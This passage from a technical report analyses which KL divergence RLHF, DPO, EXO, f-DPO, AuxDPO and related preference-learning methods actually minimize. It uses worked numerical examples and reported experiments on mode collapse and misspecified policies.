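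This result is better evidence for MARA than for the claim that ordinary training reached its target. Both answers have the same reward, so the target keeps the untrained model's odds between them. If 1 was more likely than 2 before training, it is also more likely under the target. Most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, but those that settled on 2 must have missed the target. The runs that settled on 1 may also have overshot it, depending on how much more likely 1 was in the untrained model.

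In a second experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on 10,000 English prompts from real chat conversations, using a reward model to score its answers. For testing, they sampled ten answers to each prompt in a separate set, scored them with a different reward model, and estimated how many were distinct. The baselines were GRPO and RLOO, another reinforcement-learning algorithm.

| Model | Test reward | Distinct answers out of ten | Semantic diversity |
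|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse-KL penalty | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward-KL penalty | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The standard errors on the number of distinct answers are about 0.25, so the forward-KL version of MARA is probably modestly better than the baselines, but the reverse-KL version is not clearly better. Semantic diversity, or how much the answers differ in meaning, fell in every trained model, and MARA did not restore it.

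The same was true in drug discovery, where models write molecules as strings of text. MARA replaced the rewards in REINVENT, an established algorithm, and each method could evaluate 10,000 molecules. On one task, MARA found an average of 6,834 unique high-scoring molecules over five runs, compared with 6,569 for REINVENT. A measure of broad structural variety was 59 with MARA and 67 with REINVENT, a difference within the noise. MARA equalizes the probabilities of individual strings, but many different strings can represent similar molecules or ideas.

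### The case for blaming reverse KL

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, attribute mode collapse to the direction of the divergence. They argue that GRPO minimizes a reverse KL, so training reinforces the first good solution found and neglects the rest. They propose Distribution-Matching Policy Optimization (DMPO), which is meant to approximate the forward KL.

The derivation starts from an objective that adds an entropy bonus with weight α to the average reward. The target distribution is proportional to exp(r/α). GRPO has no such bonus, so the derivation takes α to zero, which concentrates the target on the single response with the highest reward. Minimizing the forward KL would also lead to that response, so in this limit the target explains the collapse regardless of the direction of the divergence.

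If several responses share the highest reward, reward maximization alone does not determine how to divide probability among them. In the running example, the policies (1, 0, 0, 0), (0.8, 0.2, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) all have an average reward of 1. GRPO normally includes a KL penalty for moving away from the reference policy, which breaks the tie in favour of a 4 to 1 split. Li and colleagues maintain that the policy collapses to one solution despite this penalty. That may happen during training, but the optimal policy keeps the 4 to 1 split.

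DMPO also changes more than the direction of the KL. For each group of sampled responses, it computes target shares proportional to exp(r/α) and adds the squared difference between these shares and the policy's own to the GRPO loss. This term is symmetric in the two distributions, so it is neither a forward nor a reverse KL. The target shares also don't depend on the reference policy. If a group contains A and B once each, both get a share of one half, and the added term pushes the policy toward equal probabilities, much as MARA does.

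That push is weak for long answers because DMPO computes the policy's shares from the average log-probability per token. If A and B are each 100 tokens long and A is four times as likely as B, their shares are about 0.503 and 0.497, already almost equal.

DMPO improved results on a set of hard optimization problems, such as finding short routes. Its solutions scored 43.9% on a measure of quality relative to near-optimal solutions, against 40.1% for GRPO. On a version with images, the scores were 43.1% and 38.4%. These gains are useful, but the scores measure only solution quality, and a better target, a different path through training or a stronger push to explore could each have raised them.

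*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers another explanation, that maximizing average reward itself creates the pressure to collapse and a KL penalty only opposes it. The proposed fix divides each outcome's reward by its current probability, so that without a KL penalty the policy produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards. This also replaces the target and would make A and B equally likely.

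### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The most direct test keeps π* the same and changes only the direction of the divergence. A researcher would fix the reference policy, rewards and β, then train one copy of the model by reinforcement learning and another by weighted likelihood. If both copies became equally narrow and matched the odds in π*, the target would explain the narrowness. If only the reinforcement-learning copy lost good answers that π* keeps, that would support the mode-seeking explanation, although differences in sampling and optimization could also be the cause.

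Researchers can also compare an existing model with its target, using a few good responses to the same prompt, their rewards, and their probabilities under the reference policy and the trained one. If the rewards are equal and the reference odds are 4 to 1, the target odds are also 4 to 1, so a model with trained odds of 1,000 to 1 is far more concentrated than its target. Another check is to repeat the run with new random seeds. The target does not depend on the seed, so if different answers survive in different runs, as in the task of choosing 1 or 2, chance during training has affected the outcome.

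Varying β is another check. If two answers have equal rewards, their target odds should not change with β, so growing concentration at small β suggests a cause in training. When the rewards differ, the formula gives how fast the odds should grow as β shrinks and the β at which any switch in preference should occur.

A fall in accuracy needs a different explanation. Huang and colleagues report that GRPO runs, including some with a KL penalty, improved for a while, then abruptly lost accuracy. Lowering β never reduces the average reward of π*, which is never below that of the reference policy. If correct answers earn the reward, a model that becomes both narrower and less accurate on its training problems is moving away from its target.

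## Identifying which divergence a preference loss minimizes

Once we know the target, we check how the loss measures a policy's distance from it. Researchers have given four different answers for DPO. Omura and colleagues connect DPO with reverse KL, and Ji and colleagues connect it with forward KL. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) calls DPO mode-seeking but acknowledges that it does not minimize a reverse KL. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves that DPO minimizes a KL divergence between preference probabilities.

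*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) links DPO to reverse KL and its "mode-seeking nature", then a few sentences later reports the argument that DPO minimizes a forward KL. Both statements have a basis. The reverse KL is the penalty in the objective from which DPO is derived, while the forward KL comes from an idealized version of the DPO loss.

### Reverse KL: the penalty behind the derivation

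Omura and colleagues' label refers to the RLHF penalty, KL(π || π_ref), which they say "encourages mode-seeking fitting to the reference policy". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the same account and adds that reverse KL favors concentrating on a few high-reward responses.

One problem with this description of how DPO fits its target is that the model can match the reference policy perfectly, because training starts there. Unlike the single Gaussian fitted to two peaks, it doesn't have to leave anything out.

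The other problem is that the DPO loss does not contain the penalty, which affects only the form of the implicit reward. Suppose again that labellers compare only A with B and C with D. Both pairs are ties, so the reference policy already has the lowest possible loss, log 2 per comparison. The policy (0.792, 0.198, 0.008, 0.002) has the same loss, although its KL from the reference policy is 0.64.

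Changing the regularizer shows what it does control. A method called f-DPO replaces the KL penalty with another f-divergence, where f is a convex function of the ratio u = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) gives its loss as

−log σ( β f′(u_w) − β f′(u_l) ),

where f′ is the derivative of f, and u_w and u_l are the ratios for the preferred and rejected responses. The usual penalty has f(u) = u log u, so f′(u) = log u + 1. The 1 cancels in the subtraction, leaving ordinary DPO. A forward-KL penalty has f(u) = −log u and f′(u) = −1/u. Matching the reward gaps then gives the forward-KL penalty's target from the previous section.

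DPO and f-DPO use the same outer loss, −log σ. Swapping the regularizer changes the target but not how it is fitted. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* contrasts f-DPO with its own method, BPO, which changes the loss but keeps DPO's optimum.

Omura and colleagues' own method, H-DPO, also changes the target. KL(π || π_ref) equals the cross-entropy between the policy and the reference policy minus the policy's entropy, and H-DPO multiplies that entropy by α. The optimum becomes proportional to π_ref(y|x)^(1/α) exp(r(x,y)/(αβ)). With α = 0.8 and β = 0.5, the target in the running example sharpens from (0.705, 0.176, 0.095, 0.024) to (0.785, 0.139, 0.064, 0.011). When Omura and colleagues lowered α from 1 to 0.8 in a language model, its entropy fell from 1.32 to 0.98. We would expect a drop from the sharper target, whichever divergence the loss minimizes.

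### Forward KL: DPO with many responses and soft labels

Ji and colleagues reach the forward-KL label by generalizing DPO from pairs to groups. They draw K responses, y_1 to y_K, from the reference policy and compute two sets of shares:

p_r(i) = exp(r(x,y_i)/β_r) / (the sum of the same expression over all K responses),

p_π(i) = (π(y_i|x)/π_ref(y_i|x))^β_π / (the sum of the same expression over all K responses).

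p_r and p_π are each a softmax, which exponentiates a list of scores and divides each result by the total so that they add up to 1. p_r uses the reward model's scores, and p_π uses scores that come from the policy's implicit rewards. Ji and colleagues split β into two factors, β_r and β_π.

In ordinary DPO, the label is hard: one response wins and the other loses. Here p_r serves as a soft label, giving every response in the group a share of the win. The generalized DPO loss is the cross-entropy,

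−(the sum over i of p_r(i) log p_π(i)),

which equals KL(p_r || p_π) plus the entropy of p_r. Policy training cannot change that entropy, so the loss minimizes KL(p_r || p_π). Ji and colleagues' own method, efficient exact optimization (EXO), swaps the two distributions and minimizes KL(p_π || p_r).

Two theorems connect these losses to the target, and they are simplest with β_π = 1 and β_r = β, the setting Ji and colleagues use in most of their analysis. With these values, as K goes to infinity, the gradient of the generalized DPO loss becomes the gradient of the forward KL, KL(π* || π) (Theorem 3.3), and the gradient of the EXO loss becomes the gradient of the reverse KL, KL(π || π*) (Theorem 3.2). The reverse KL gradient is −1/β times the gradient of the RLHF objective. Both theorems hold for any values of the model's parameters, so they apply even when the model cannot represent π*.

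In the running example, suppose a group of ten responses matches the reference policy exactly, with four copies of A, one of B, four of C and one of D. Each good response has a weight of 7.39 and each bad one a weight of 1, for a total of about 41.9. The four copies of A together get 4 × 7.39/41.9, or 0.705, which is A's probability under π*. The other responses also get their target probabilities. Adding up the shares in p_π in the same way gives the policy's probabilities. A very large random sample comes close to the reference policy's proportions, so KL(p_r || p_π) approaches KL(π* || π).

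EXO approximates the reverse KL by reweighting the same samples instead of drawing new ones from the trained policy. If the trained policy moves toward responses that the reference policy rarely produces, a few rare samples receive most of the weight.

### The distance from the theorem to ordinary DPO

Ordinary DPO has K = 2, which matters even with perfect soft labels. The table gives the average KL(p_r || p_π) for two policies in the example, with β_π = 1 and β_r = 0.5. One is the untrained reference policy. The other matches the target except that D has a probability of one in a million, with the difference spread proportionally over the other responses.

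| Responses per group | Reference policy | Target without D |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.164 | 0.456 |
| 4 | 0.279 | 0.340 |
| 8 | 0.317 | 0.263 |
| Infinitely many | 0.328 | 0.217 |

The bottom row is the forward KL to the target, which favours the policy without D. With pairs, the loss favours the untrained policy, because D gets a large share of any pair it appears in (one half against C, and 12% against A or B) and neglecting it increases the loss a lot. In a large group, D's share shrinks toward its target probability of 2.4%.

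In this example, the ranking changes between four and eight sampled responses only because there are just four possible responses. A language model can produce vastly more, and a handful of samples will miss most of them. Ji and colleagues used groups of four and eight in their experiments.

DPO also splits β differently, with β_π = β and β_r = 1. Theorem 3.3 still applies, but the target for β = 1 replaces π*, and a blend proportional to π^β π_ref^(1−β) replaces π. At β = 0.1, a response that is a million times less likely under the trained policy than under the reference policy is only about four times less likely under the blend, before normalization. This leaves the optimum unchanged but removes much of the forward KL's penalty for missing responses.

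Hard labels are less of an obstacle. If labellers follow Bradley–Terry and data are unlimited, 73% of the comparisons between A and C favour A and 27% favour C. Because cross-entropy is linear in the label, averaging the loss over these comparisons gives the same result as using a soft label of 0.73, which is the soft label at β_r = 1.

*Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (2024) separately derives the same group loss but recovers DPO differently, by setting K = 2 and letting the reward temperature, which plays the role of β_r, go to zero. The response with the higher reward then wins every time, so no finite reward gap minimizes the loss. The two papers thus both call DPO a special case of the same group loss, but they make opposite assumptions about how consistently labellers choose.

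Researchers can also test these changes one at a time in an ablation. The ablation in *BRAIn* (2024) starts from DPO, replaces the hard labels with soft ones, and then replaces 16 pairs with a softmax over 32 responses.

Some papers nevertheless use the forward-KL label without stating its conditions. *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025) states that DPO optimizes a forward KL between the optimal and learned policies. It then proposes a reverse-KL replacement for diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise.

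### Reversing the direction with hard labels

EXO also has a version for preference pairs, but its optimum differs from DPO's. The reverse KL would be infinite if a label gave the losing response zero probability, so Ji and colleagues give the winner a probability of 1 − ε and the loser ε, with ε = 0.001. *f-PO* (2024) writes the resulting loss as a divergence between distributions over the two responses.

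To find the optimum, let p be the probability that labellers prefer y1, and let q = σ(d) be the preference probability that the policy implies, where d is its implicit reward gap. With probability p the label is (1 − ε, ε), and otherwise it is (ε, 1 − ε). Averaging EXO's loss over both cases and setting the slope with respect to q to zero gives

d = (2p − 1) log((1 − ε)/ε).

For A and C, p is 0.731 and d is about 3.19, although the true reward gap is 1. With β_π = 0.5, the best policy gives good responses 99.8% of the probability, compared with 88% under π*. The optimum becomes more concentrated as ε decreases.

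The reverse KL takes the logarithm of the label, so averaging the loss over random labels gives a different result from using the average label. DPO does not have this problem because its loss is linear in the label. Neither does EXO with a reward model, because p_r is already a soft label and a matching policy brings the divergence to zero. Ji and colleagues find that EXO outperforms DPO on preference pairs, but the two losses can differ in their targets as well as in the direction of the KL.

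### Mode-seeking: the push on rejected responses

Tajwar and colleagues use "mode-seeking" to describe how training moves probability. Weighted likelihood training only raises the log-probability of sampled responses, while DPO also lowers the log-probability of the rejected response, which they call a negative gradient. They argue that the freed probability goes disproportionately to responses that are already likely under the current policy, and support this with lemmas about individual training steps.

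The "mode" here is a mode of the current policy, which may not be a mode of the target. In the running example, C is one of the reference policy's two most likely responses, but it has less than 10% probability under the target. A tendency to favour the current policy's modes could therefore slow progress toward π*.

This account is compatible with the objectives sharing an optimum, which Tajwar and colleagues accept when data coverage is full and computation is unlimited. At π*, the upward and downward pushes cancel on average, so we cannot tell which divergence a loss minimizes from the presence of a negative gradient.

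### What ordinary DPO minimizes

Gopalan and colleagues' Proposition 1 describes the loss itself, with pairs and ordinary labels. The derivation starts from the average DPO loss on a pair with unlimited data. In terms of p and q, it is

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q).

Adding and subtracting the entropy of the labellers' choice, H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), turns this into

H(p) + p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

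The last two terms are KL(p || q), the KL divergence between two Bernoulli distributions, which describe a single event with two possible outcomes. The outcomes here are "the labeller picks y1" and "the labeller picks y2". Training cannot change H(p), so minimizing the loss over the whole dataset means minimizing

the sum over pairs of n(y1,y2) KL(p(y1,y2) || q(y1,y2)),

where n is the number of times labellers compare the pair. For several prompts, the sum runs over those too.

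For A and C, H(p) is 0.582, the lowest loss in the earlier calculation. The KL term is 0.111 at the start of training, falls to zero when the implicit reward gap is 1, and rises to 0.273 when the gap reaches 3.

Gopalan and colleagues describe this as a projection. Every policy has an implicit reward function, and DPO selects the policy whose preference probabilities are closest to the labellers', weighting each pair by its count. Gopalan and colleagues show with a three-response example that the counts influence which policy DPO selects when no policy in the class has the right reward gaps.

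A divergence between π* and π depends only on those two distributions, but the DPO loss also depends on which pairs labellers compare, so the sum is not such a divergence in either direction. In the example from the table above, the policy without D is closer to the target than the reference policy is in both directions, with a forward KL of 0.217 against 0.328 and a reverse KL of 0.024 against 0.434.

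DPO ranks them in the opposite order when both responses in each pair come from the reference policy. At β = 0.5, the average Bernoulli KL is 0.252 for the policy without D and 0.055 for the reference policy. If instead 49% of comparisons are between A and B, 49% between A and C, and 2% between C and D, the averages become 0.037 and 0.054, respectively, and the ranking reverses. The target and the policies did not change, so no function of π* and π alone could produce both rankings.

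Gopalan and colleagues call their projection a reverse KL, although the labellers' distribution comes first. KL(p || q) is a forward KL when the direction is named relative to the distribution being fitted. *f-PO* calls KL(π || π*) forward, while Ji and colleagues call it reverse. Because usage varies, the order of the two distributions in the formula is a safer guide than the name.

The forward direction makes DPO mass-covering in a limited sense, since it discourages the policy from ruling out either outcome of a comparison. This is much weaker than requiring the policy to produce both responses. Suppose labellers are evenly split between responses A and B, but the ratio of A's probability to B's is a million times higher under the policy than under π*. At β = 0.1, the policy still implies only an 80% preference for A, and the KL for that comparison is about 0.22.

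### Reading a new loss

Some losses directly measure a divergence between response distributions. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) defines a target distribution and then chooses a divergence from the α-divergence family, which runs from forward KL at α = 0 to reverse KL at α = 1. At α = 0 the method is the same as KL-DPG, an earlier algorithm that fits a language model to an explicit target.

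For an unfamiliar loss, it helps to write down what the loss averages over and which two distributions it compares, in order. The last column of the table shows whether each description holds exactly or only in a limit. Every row assumes unlimited data.

| Loss | Averages over | Compares | Direction | Exact or in a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF with the usual KL penalty | The policy's own responses | π with π* | Reverse | Exact, up to a constant and a factor of β |
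| Weighted likelihood, KL-DPG | Responses weighted to represent the target | π* with π | Forward | Exact, up to a constant |
| Generalized DPO with soft labels | Groups of K responses from π_ref | Reward shares with policy shares | Forward | Exact for the shares; for π* and π, only as K → ∞ with β_π = 1 |
| EXO with a reward model | Groups of K responses from π_ref | Policy shares with reward shares | Reverse | Exact for the shares; for π and π*, only as K → ∞ with β_π = 1 |
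| EXO with preference pairs | Labelled pairs | The policy's preference probability with a smoothed label | Reverse | Exact for each label, but the optimum is generally not π* |
| DPO | Labelled pairs | The labellers' preference probability with the policy's | Forward | Exact for preference probabilities, up to a constant |
| f-DPO | Labelled pairs | The same as DPO, with a different implicit reward | Forward | Exact for preference probabilities, but the target depends on f |

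## When the policy cannot represent the target

In the examples so far, the policy could nearly always match π*. When no choice of parameters can reproduce π*, the model is misspecified. The forward and reverse KL can then favour different policies, even with unlimited data and training that finds the best available policy. The labels "mode-seeking" and "mass-covering" come from this setting.

### How far language models are from their targets

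Ji and colleagues base their criticism of DPO on the claim that language models cannot represent the target. A language model is autoregressive, meaning it writes one token at a time and computes each token's probability from the text so far. The target weights finished responses by their reward. To sample from it token by token, a model has to account at every step for how good the possible endings are.

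Shi and colleagues give the exact requirement. Under π*, each next token has its reference probability multiplied by a factor proportional to

the average of exp(r(x,y)/β) over the ways in which π_ref would finish the response.

Suppose β is 0.1 and, after a certain token, one completion in 1,000 earns a reward of 1 while the rest earn 0. The average of exp(reward/β) is then about 23, so the target raises this token's odds 23-fold against a token that never leads to a reward. A reward model scores the finished response, but the policy has to account for these rare successes when it sets the token's probability. Shi and colleagues conclude that a policy is more prone to misspecification than a reward model of the same size.

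*Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021), which Ji and colleagues cite, proves that some targets are too hard for any autoregressive model of reasonable size. The proof uses logic problems. For example, a prompt might contain a formula with 100 true-or-false variables, and a response earns a reward of 1 if its values make the formula true. Checking a response is quick, but choosing the first value well requires knowing whether any solution starts that way, and no known method can determine this quickly for every formula. Under a standard assumption of complexity theory, Lin and colleagues prove that for some distributions of this kind, the model's size must grow faster than any polynomial in the length of the text, regardless of how much data it is trained on or for how long.

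Whether such a problem makes the target hard to reach also depends on β. Suppose the formula has one solution and the reference policy picks each value by a coin flip, so the solution has probability 2^(−100) under the reference policy. Its probability under the target reaches one half only when β falls to about 0.014. At β = 0.1, the reward multiplies the solution's odds by about 22,000, which leaves its probability negligible, so the reference policy already approximates the target very closely.

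The theorem describes the worst case as texts get longer and does not measure how far a particular model is from a particular target. Lin and colleagues also show that autoregressive models with hidden intermediate steps can avoid the limit, but the probability of a given response then becomes hard to compute. A model that reasons in text before answering has roughly this form if only the answer counts as the response.

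Other evidence about the size of the gap is indirect. Gopalan and colleagues point out that a model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 responses of 100 tokens, so a policy can almost never match an arbitrary reward function exactly, though it may come very close. *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023) describes models that plan a little ahead and outperform larger ordinary Transformers on several tasks. This suggests that predicting the next token without planning hurts performance, but those tasks did not involve reward-tilted targets. Neither result measures how close a real language model can get to π*.

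### An example where pair frequency matters more than direction

Gopalan and colleagues construct a small example of misspecification. A prompt has three responses with rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the reference policy is uniform. The policy has a single parameter, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to

(e^θ, e^(−θ), 1).

Response 3's probability is therefore always between those of the other two. Under the target, response 1 has the middle probability because it has the middle reward. The policy can correctly make response 2 the most likely, but only by making response 1 the least likely.

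The values in the table were calculated for this report with β = 2 and are not from Gopalan and colleagues' paper. J is the RLHF objective under the true reward. Each DPO row assumes unlimited Bradley–Terry preferences on the pairs listed in that row.

| Policy | θ | Probabilities of 1, 2, 3 | Average reward | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 2.00 | 2.000 |
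| Target | Not available | 0.307, 0.506, 0.186 | 2.32 | 2.163 |
| Reverse-KL fit (RLHF with the true reward) | −0.33 | 0.230, 0.448, 0.321 | 2.13 | 2.055 |
| Forward-KL fit | −0.30 | 0.239, 0.438, 0.323 | 2.11 | 2.055 |
| DPO, all pairs equally common | −0.21 | 0.265, 0.406, 0.328 | 2.08 | 2.048 |
| DPO, only 1 with 2 | −0.25 | 0.254, 0.419, 0.326 | 2.09 | 2.052 |
| DPO, only 2 with 3 | −1.00 | 0.090, 0.665, 0.245 | 2.42 | 1.888 |
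| DPO, only 1 with 3 | 0.50 | 0.506, 0.186, 0.307 | 1.88 | 1.722 |

The two KL fits are almost the same policy. DPO's θ ranges from −1 to 0.5 depending on which pairs labellers compare, and that range is about 50 times the difference between the KL fits. The direction of the divergence therefore predicts very little here, but whether training helps or harms can depend on how often labellers compare each pair.

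In the last row, labellers prefer response 1 to response 3 about 73% of the time, and DPO matches this exactly at θ = 0.5. But raising the probability of response 1 lowers that of response 2, the best of the three, and no comparison in the data penalizes this. As a result, the average reward falls below the untrained policy's.

Comparing only 2 with 3 causes the opposite error. The average reward rises to 2.42, above the target's, but the policy moves so far from the reference policy that J falls below its starting value.

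Gopalan and colleagues ran DPO on this example with two sets of pair counts, and their results match β = 1. With 50 comparisons of 1 with 3 and five of each of the other two pairs, θ was 0.40 and the average reward fell by about 0.1. With ten comparisons of each pair, θ was −0.43 and the average reward rose by 0.17. If the other two pairs are equally common, DPO starts to move the wrong way when comparisons of 1 with 3 are about 3.6 times as common as either of those pairs.

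This imbalance could arise in a dataset that someone filtered or assembled from other models' responses. It would not arise if the reference policy generated both responses in every pair, because a uniform policy produces the three pairs equally often. A reference policy that covers every response is not enough to prevent the imbalance, since the one in the example gives each response a probability of a third.

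### An example where direction matters

Shi and colleagues use the same family of policies with different rewards to show that RLHF can outperform DPO. Responses 1 and 2 each have reward r, and response 3 has reward 0. The target now has two equal peaks, and the policy family places the bad response between them. This is a three-point version of fitting one Gaussian to two peaks.

With r = 1 and β = 0.1, the target gives responses 1 and 2 a probability of almost exactly one half each, but the policy cannot favour both over response 3. RLHF with the true reward moves θ to about 10 or −10 and puts more than 99.99% of the probability on one good response. The forward-KL fit is θ = 0, which leaves the policy uniform and gives the bad response a probability of one third.

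DPO also stays at θ = 0 when all pairs are equally common, because the labellers' preference for 1 over 3 pushes θ up and their preference for 2 over 3 pushes it down by the same amount. The usual labels describe this outcome well, with RLHF mode-seeking and DPO mass-covering. RLHF's error lowers the shared objective J much less, leaving it at 0.890 against 0.667 for DPO.

The difference disappears when β is large. For β of at least r/3, the gain in reward from choosing a side does not exceed the added KL penalty, so RLHF stays uniform too. In Gopalan and colleagues' example, the target has a single peak that the policy can follow, so the KL fits stay close together. The labels therefore predict a difference only if the policy class is limited, the target has several peaks that the policy cannot cover without putting probability somewhere bad, and the tilt is strong enough to make choosing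 one peak worthwhile.

### RLHF also needs a better reward model

In both examples, RLHF had the true reward. Shi and colleagues prove in their Proposition 3 that RLHF then never does worse than DPO, whatever the limits of the policy class, and sometimes does better. This is because RLHF's second stage directly maximizes the true objective over the available policies, whereas DPO fits preferences and maximizes that objective only indirectly.

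Online DPO, which collects new pairs of responses from the current policy during training, does not necessarily close the gap with RLHF. Shi and colleagues consider a sampler, PILAF, that mixes ordinary pairs from the policy with pairs in which one response comes from a version of the policy moved further from the reference policy and the other from a version moved closer to it. When the policy fits the true reward differences well, this sampling makes the online DPO loss approximate the RLHF objective. The approximation breaks down when the policy cannot fit those differences, and Proposition 4 gives a numerical example in which RLHF still does better.

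If the reward model is limited and the policy is not, DPO has the advantage (Proposition 5), as in the earlier example where RLHF returned the reference policy unchanged.

When the reward model and the policy have the same limits, RLHF and DPO return the same policy (Proposition 6). In the earlier example with rewards of 2, 3 and 1, suppose the reward model can only give scores of the form (c, −c, 0), the same pattern as the policy's implicit rewards. Fitting it to comparisons between only responses 1 and 3 gives c = 1. At β = 2, RLHF turns those scores into θ = 0.5, the same bad policy that DPO reached. RLHF has reduced the reverse KL to its learned target to zero but made the model worse. In this setting, any advantage for RLHF has to come from the quality of its reward model, not from the direction of the KL.

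Online DPO can outperform both methods even then (Proposition 7), because sampling new responses reveals which comparisons matter for the responses it currently produces. When one class is larger than the other and neither contains the truth, Shi and colleagues find some examples where one method does better and others where the other does.

The experiments testing these predictions used GPT-2-large, which has 774 million parameters. An existing model that scores harmlessness supplied the true reward. The policy was weakened by freezing the first half of its blocks, the layers that process the text in turn. The reward model was weakened by training only its last block and output layer. Each comparison used three random seeds.

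| Reward model | Policy | Better method |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | Half the blocks frozen | RLHF |
| Weakened | Fully trained | Online DPO |
| Weakened | Half the blocks frozen | Online DPO |

The first two rows agree with the propositions. Shi and colleagues attribute the third to the reward model being the weaker of the two. This is plausible, but the theory allows either result in that case.

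These experiments cannot isolate the effect of representational capacity. Freezing half the blocks also changes how training proceeds, and nobody knows whether the fully trained model could represent π*. RLHF's lead over online DPO grew as Shi and colleagues scaled up the rewards, even with the true reward and nothing frozen. Whatever caused that could also explain some of RLHF's lead in the first row. The second row is more informative about the labels, because RLHF lost while still using a reverse-KL objective.

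### Correcting DPO for a limited policy

Gopalan and colleagues propose a method, AuxDPO, that is meant to bring DPO closer to the RLHF solution. It starts from the fact that a limited policy cannot exploit every difference in reward. Consider adding an amount δ(y) to the reward of each response. If the average of

δ(y) ∇log π_ref(y|x)

over the reference policy's responses is zero, no small change to the parameters can gain from the addition. (∇log π_ref(y|x) is the direction in which the parameters must move to make y more likely.) RLHF with a large β would then return the same policy with or without δ, to a first approximation.

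AuxDPO uses these additions to explain preferences that the policy cannot fit. It gives each response in the dataset an adjustable offset δ and replaces the implicit reward gap in the DPO loss with

implicit reward gap + δ(y_w) − δ(y_l).

Training adjusts the offsets along with the policy. A penalty keeps the average described above close to zero, so the offsets do not fit the part of the reward that the policy should learn.

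In the example with rewards of 2, 3 and 1, the condition on the average requires responses 1 and 2 to have equal offsets. At β = 1 and θ = −0.5, the policy's implicit rewards are (−0.5, 0.5, 0), up to a shared constant. Adding offsets of (1.5, 1.5, 0) gives (1, 2, 0), which has the same gaps as (2, 3, 1). This solution fits every comparison perfectly, so the pair counts no longer matter. Gopalan and colleagues report θ = −0.50 for AuxDPO with both their balanced and unbalanced data.

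However, the exact RLHF solution at β = 1 is about −1.0, twice as far from the reference policy. The derivation assumes a large β, and the two solutions converge as β grows, reaching −0.050 and −0.053 at β = 10. At small β, the approximation can miss the behaviour that matters most, RLHF's choice of one peak. With two good responses and one bad one, AuxDPO also returns θ = 0, because responses 1 and 2 have equal rewards and equal offsets. AuxDPO does remove DPO's dependence on pair counts in these examples.

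AuxDPO did considerably better than DPO on language models. Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on preference pairs from either MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, or UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. In both settings they tested the model on MMLU-Pro, where it had scored 25.37% before this training.

| Training pairs | DPO | IPO | DPOP | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
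| UltraFeedback | 27.06% | 31.73% | 32.64% | 39.26% |
| MMLU-Pro | 46.60% | 47.17% | 48.25% | 51.95% |

They also measured how often three models scored the preferred response above the rejected one. AuxDPO had the largest improvement in nearly every comparison. One exception was Llama-3.2-1B trained on UltraFeedback and tested on MMLU-Pro, where IPO gained 14.58% and AuxDPO 12.52%.

Gopalan and colleagues also varied how much of each model they trained. Accuracy generally rose as they unfroze more of the model, with diminishing returns beyond 75% of the blocks. AuxDPO's lead over DPO was large when they trained only the last block or a small adapter inside it, as we would expect if AuxDPO compensates for limited capacity. The diminishing returns suggest that the fully trained models had enough capacity for this task, although ranking pairs correctly is much easier than matching π*.

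The gains may instead arise because an offset can absorb part of the loss on a pair, which reduces the pressure on the policy to keep widening its gap. This could help with noisy or one-sided labels even if the policy were flexible enough to match the target. A comparison with RLHF would show whether AuxDPO approaches the RLHF solution, but Gopalan and colleagues compared it only with other direct methods.

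### Right-or-wrong rewards and a small β

The mode-seeking label gives its clearest prediction for tasks where a program marks each answer right or wrong. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) analyses this case. As β approaches zero, the target approaches the reference policy with all wrong answers removed, which Dymetman calls the filtered model.

For a limited policy, what matters is how the objective ranks the alternatives. Let π and π′ be two policies, and let v and v′ be their shares of correct answers. Dymetman shows that

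KL(π || π*) − KL(π′ || π*) = KL(π || π_ref) − KL(π′ || π_ref) − (v − v′)/β.

The last term grows without limit as β shrinks, so any policy with a higher share of correct answers eventually ranks first, even if it has lost nearly all the reference policy's variety.

Dymetman illustrates this with five responses, of which the first three are correct. The filtered model assigns them probabilities (0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0). One candidate policy, (0.186, 0.409, 0.335, 0.028, 0.042), nearly matches the filtered model but gives wrong answers 7% of the time. Another, (0.05, 0.05, 0.88, 0.01, 0.01), is wrong only 2% of the time but gives the same correct answer 88% of the time. His reference probabilities imply that the second candidate ranks higher when β is below about 0.064.

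An autoregressive model can easily learn to repeat one correct answer, because it only has to make the right token likely at each step. To reproduce the filtered model, it must balance the probabilities of all correct answers wherever they branch. Dymetman therefore expects a small β to push a limited policy towards a few nearly fixed answers. He presents this as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem.

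Dymetman tested it on sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, which makes nine of the 27 correct. The reference policy can use both earlier tokens when choosing the last one, and it is correct about 35% of the time. The trained policy can use only the middle token when choosing the last, so it has no direct information about the first. With so few sequences, he could compute the objective and its gradient exactly, without sampling.

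The target column in this table comes from the formula for π*, using the reference policy's 35%.

| β | Correct under the target | Most common sequences under the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% | (0,0,0) at 37%, the rest spread over about 18 others |
| 0.2 | 98.8% | (0,0,0) at 63%, (1,1,1) at 20%, (2,2,2) at 14% |
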